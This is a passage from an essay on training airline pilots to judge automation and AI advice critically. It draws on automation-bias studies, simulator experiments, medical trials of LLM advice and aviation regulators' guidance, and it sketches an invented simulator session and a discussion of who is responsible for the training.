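Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since some of the trained students still missed the first failure. But a fall from 80 to 18 percent is large, and Skitka's training about automation bias also reduced errors of commission. Bahner and colleagues tested their students straight after the practice, so their results don't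 show whether the gains would last through six months of flying with a system that hardly ever fails.

### Making practice less predictable

Pilots in recurrent training often know which failure is coming. A Dutch simulator experiment tested whether this makes the training less useful. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type largely unfamiliar to them. Each flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in all, in which an engine or the rudder failed.

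Ten of the pilots knew what would fail and repeated similar runs in blocks. The researchers told the other ten only that something would go wrong, and for this group they mixed the order of the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side of the aircraft affected.

In the main test, one engine lost much of its power and the rudder then lost most of its effect, a combination that neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air. During practice, the pilots with varied runs had taken longer to identify what was wrong, so an instructor who judged the training by speed would have preferred the less effective method.

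The benefit did not extend to another test, in which the airspeed indicator slowly became wrong, a problem unrelated to the failures the pilots had practised. Pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify the problem and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, rather than how to handle surprises in general.

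The test came soon after the practice, so this study doesn't show lasting effects either. Its pilots also had no advice to accept or reject. Even so, the study gives airlines a reason to vary the errors in a system's advice during training, because crews who always meet the same error may learn to look only for that one.

### Training people to use AI advice

Aviation has prototype AI advisers that pilots could practise with. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes one that links a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a flight simulator. The adviser draws on aircraft documentation and can suggest a suitable airport after a failure. Professional pilots took part in an initial evaluation, which examined how useful the recommendations were but not how to train the people who receive them. The closest evidence on training comes from medicine.

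Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a trial with doctors in Pakistan who had already completed AI training. The registry entry, DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), lists 44 participants, whose training had to include hands-on practice in evaluating a model's output. Some doctors received advice containing errors and others received error-free advice, and all were free to ignore it.

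*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors given correct AI advice with doctors given erroneous AI advice. Both groups used AI, and both had been trained. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and those with erroneous advice scored 14 points lower, according to the health newsletter AI-Rx. The newsletter misreads the study's design when it blames exposure to AI and concludes that the problem isn't one of education. The result shows that wrong advice can still mislead trained doctors, but without an untrained group it can't show how much the training helped.

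Practising with AI can also improve a person's own judgement. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment reported in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who practised with AI predictions and then worked without them were right 71.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for people who never had AI help. Those who had AI help both during and after practice reached 81.3 percent. These figures measure overall accuracy, which could improve without people getting better at catching the AI's mistakes.

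A very accurate system might be a poor teacher, because trainees can copy its answers. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) makes this argument but leaves testing it to future experiments. It also points out that people need knowledge to check an answer, so novices may learn little from a system's errors unless someone explains them. If so, an instructor who shows trainee pilots a wrong recommendation also needs to explain the error.

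Teaching people where a system fails is harder if its failures have no pattern they can recognise. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines why an earlier teaching method did not work for large language models. It proposes measuring whether users can predict the system's errors, as well as whether they do better with it. An airline could measure this cheaply by giving pilots descriptions of 20 flights and asking on which flights the system would make errors.

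There is little evidence on how long the lessons last. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports a study in which people learned how a robot makes decisions and were tested immediately and again later. People who had studied wrong examples, or had explained the decisions to themselves, gave more correct answers on the later test than on the first, while the comparison group gave fewer. The paper presents this as a sign of better retention, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

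### What regulators ask airlines to teach

Airline training already covers parts of critical evaluation. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2022 advisory circular on flight path management, AC 120-123, treats hand flying, using automation and monitoring as parts of the single job of keeping the aircraft on a safe path with enough speed and height. The circular is guidance, so American airlines may meet their obligations in other ways.

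Many airlines also use competency-based training, in which instructors assess defined abilities instead of counting hours or set manoeuvres. The abilities include managing the flight path with automation and by hand, solving problems, and managing workload. Evidence-based training applies the same idea to qualified pilots' regular sessions, and uses data from accidents, incidents and routine flights to choose what they practise. ICAO published a manual on it in 2013. This approach suits critical evaluation because an instructor can grade how a crew reached a decision. But data from past flights can provide little information about a system that no airline has used yet.

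In 2019, the year of the second 737 MAX accident, the United States and several other countries asked ICAO's assembly to address pilots' dependence on automation through better training. EASA had already been working on the problem. *Smoothing Automation's Path* (Werfelman, 2012) reports a talk by EASA official Michel Masson, whose colleagues had listed more than 100 problems in how crews and automation interact. They gave 12 top priority, including the decline of manual and cognitive skills through lack of practice.

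Masson paired each training objective with a design objective. If a manual tells pilots to select the appropriate level of automation, pilots have to be able to do so, and the system has to make that choice possible or advise on it. The same method would work for AI-based systems. If pilots have to check a recommendation against independent data, designers have to provide that data and leave pilots enough time to use it.

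European rules on AI are still general. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard an output. Aviation has its own rules, but EASA has to take these requirements into account when it writes them. Under its concept paper of March 2024, organisations should adapt their training for both users and developers to the particular features of AI. Any detailed requirements for airline crews would fit best in the later proposal on areas such as flight operations.

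ECA and IFALPA want pilots to train in critical thinking, decision-making under stress and the use of intuition, and to challenge AI outputs when necessary. These aims are reasonable, but an instructor can't grade "critical thinking" without deciding which actions in the cockpit demonstrate it.

### One session in the simulator

Pilots could practice all five skills in a session of about four hours built around a system that recommends diversion airports. The example below is invented, but it applies the lessons of the experiments.

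1. The instructor explains what the system uses (weather, fuel, runway lengths and the aircraft's condition) and what it leaves out, such as traffic. She says that it will sometimes be wrong, but not when or how often.
2. In every exercise the crew first names an airport and gives a reason. Only then does the recommendation appear. If the crew has no time for this, they say so and go on.
3. In the first exercise, smoke is coming from the galley and the crew can't find its source. The system recommends an airport 12 minutes away, and it is right. A good crew glances at the weather and the runway length, turns at once and does any further checks on the way.
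4. In the second, the flaps jam, so the aircraft has to land fast and needs 1,950 metres of runway. The system recommends an airport with 2,400 metres. But builders have closed the first 600, which leaves 1,800, and the aircraft would overrun by 150 metres. The closure appears in the crew's flight documents, and the controller knows about it too. The crew has 40 minutes of spare fuel.
5. In the third, the crew has shut down one of two engines. The system passes over an airport 15 minutes away and recommends one 35 minutes away. This looks wrong, because crews normally land at the nearest suitable airport after losing an engine. But the cloud is low, so they may have to abandon the approach, and the nearer airport lies in a valley. Climbing out of it requires a gradient of 4 percent, and the aircraft can manage only 2.5 percent on one engine. The approach chart and the performance tables show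 this.
6. The debrief begins before the crew learns which recommendations were right. Each pilot writes down what they checked, how confident they were and what would have changed their mind.

The third exercise is needed because of the second. A crew that has just been misled by the system may reject its next unusual recommendation without assessing it, and an airline that used only wrong advice in training would teach its pilots to do that.

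To debrief the crew, the instructor needs a record of how their decision developed. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinics record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then look for changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. An eye tracker could also record where each pilot looked. ECA and IFALPA say that such monitoring should be voluntary and not be used to punish pilots, which is sensible if an airline wants crews to be willing to make mistakes in the simulator.

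The instructor gives up to two points for each of the five skills and records the result separately. In the exercise with the jammed flaps, four crews might score as follows:

| What the crew did | Reasoning | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Found the closure in the documents and chose another airport | 10 | Right |
| Rejected the airport because the captain disliked it | 2 | Right |
| Asked the controller for the usable length and got the wrong figure | 8 | Wrong |
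| Accepted the recommendation without a check | 1 | Wrong |

Adding the two scores together would hide the difference that matters most. The second crew was lucky and needs more training than the third.

The airline also has to find out whether training has made its pilots better at telling good advice from bad or only more suspicious. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5 percent of trials, and most of the advice they rejected was correct. By the paper's figures, they rejected about 28 percent of the correct advice and 39 percent of the wrong advice. Richer displays made them accept more advice but did not make them noticeably better at telling the two kinds apart. Training should widen the gap between the two rejection rates. If it raised both by 20 percentage points, crews would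 catch more errors but would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

One recommendation in three is wrong in the session, far more than in a system fit for service, so crews might return to work expecting too many errors. Scoring can't fix this, but the instructor can tell crews the real rate, and the airline can add short tablet exercises in which nearly all the advice is right. The airline should also change the session's order and errors regularly, because pilots talk to each other. Six months later, it could test whether the training had transferred and lasted by giving the same crews a different kind of error and comparing them with crews who had spent the same hours on ordinary practice.

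### Whether a trained pilot is a responsible pilot

An airline might think that once it has taught its pilots where the system fails and how to check it, a pilot who accepts bad advice is solely to blame.

Training removes some excuses. A captain who has practised looking for closed runways can't say later that it never occurred to her that one might be closed. Under the knowledge condition, her training makes that possibility something she should have known about.

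But an airline can't train pilots to handle a system its supplier hasn't disclosed. More simulator time would not have taught the Lion Air crew how MCAS worked, because Boeing had not told them about it. Training also can't give pilots more time to respond. Practice might help a pilot recognise a fault in five seconds instead of ten, but the careful captain whose autopilot suddenly raised the nose had only two seconds.

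A certificate shows only that a pilot attended a course, perhaps years ago. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who reported relevant practice performed no better than those who reported none. After an accident, an investigator should ask what the pilot could reasonably have done that day, given the skills pilots actually retain from such training.

"Responsible" can also describe someone's character, as in Hart's remark that a responsible person takes their duties seriously. Training gives pilots an ability but doesn't guarantee that they will use it. A captain can pass every exercise and still read her phone during a descent. Another captain behaves responsibly if she says she hasn't been trained on a new system and asks to fly without it.

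Relying on training can also shift blame onto the pilot. A manufacturer that knows of a fault can correct it, or it can describe the fault in a course and cite the course after an accident. Training can then become a cheap substitute for good design. Masson told his audience that poor design demands more guidance and more competence from the user, and that it is "reductive" to point at only one element when a system breaks down.

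One safeguard would be to measure how many crews still fail after the training. If two in ten well-trained crews accept the airport with the closed runway, the manufacturer and the airline know that some crews will do so in service. It would then be misleading to treat those pilots as unusually careless, because the companies accepted such failures when they chose to train pilots rather than correct the system.

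### Who owes the training

The manufacturer knows the most about how its system fails, so it owes airlines that knowledge in a form they can teach. It could supply realistic cases from its own tests in which the system was wrong, with an explanation of each. Regulators could make this a condition of approval. If the manufacturer can't describe the failures well enough for anyone to recognise them, the airline has a reason to restrict the system to decisions that crews can easily check.

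The airline owes its pilots simulator time, instructors who understand the system, and enough regular practice to maintain their skills. It should pay for the training hours, because it chose the system and expects to profit from it. Requiring pilots to complete a tablet course on their days off would shift the burden to the people with the least say in the purchase. The regulator owes a minimum standard, so that an airline that trains properly isn't at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and it should check what crews can do as well as which courses they have attended.

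Pilots should attend the training, make an honest effort, admit what they don't understand and report errors they find in service, since instructors may use those reports in later exercises. A captain whose airline never offered the training should still say that she isn't ready to use the system, and the airline has a duty to let her fly without it. If it assigns her to use the system anyway, it bears most of the blame for mistakes that proper training would have prevented.
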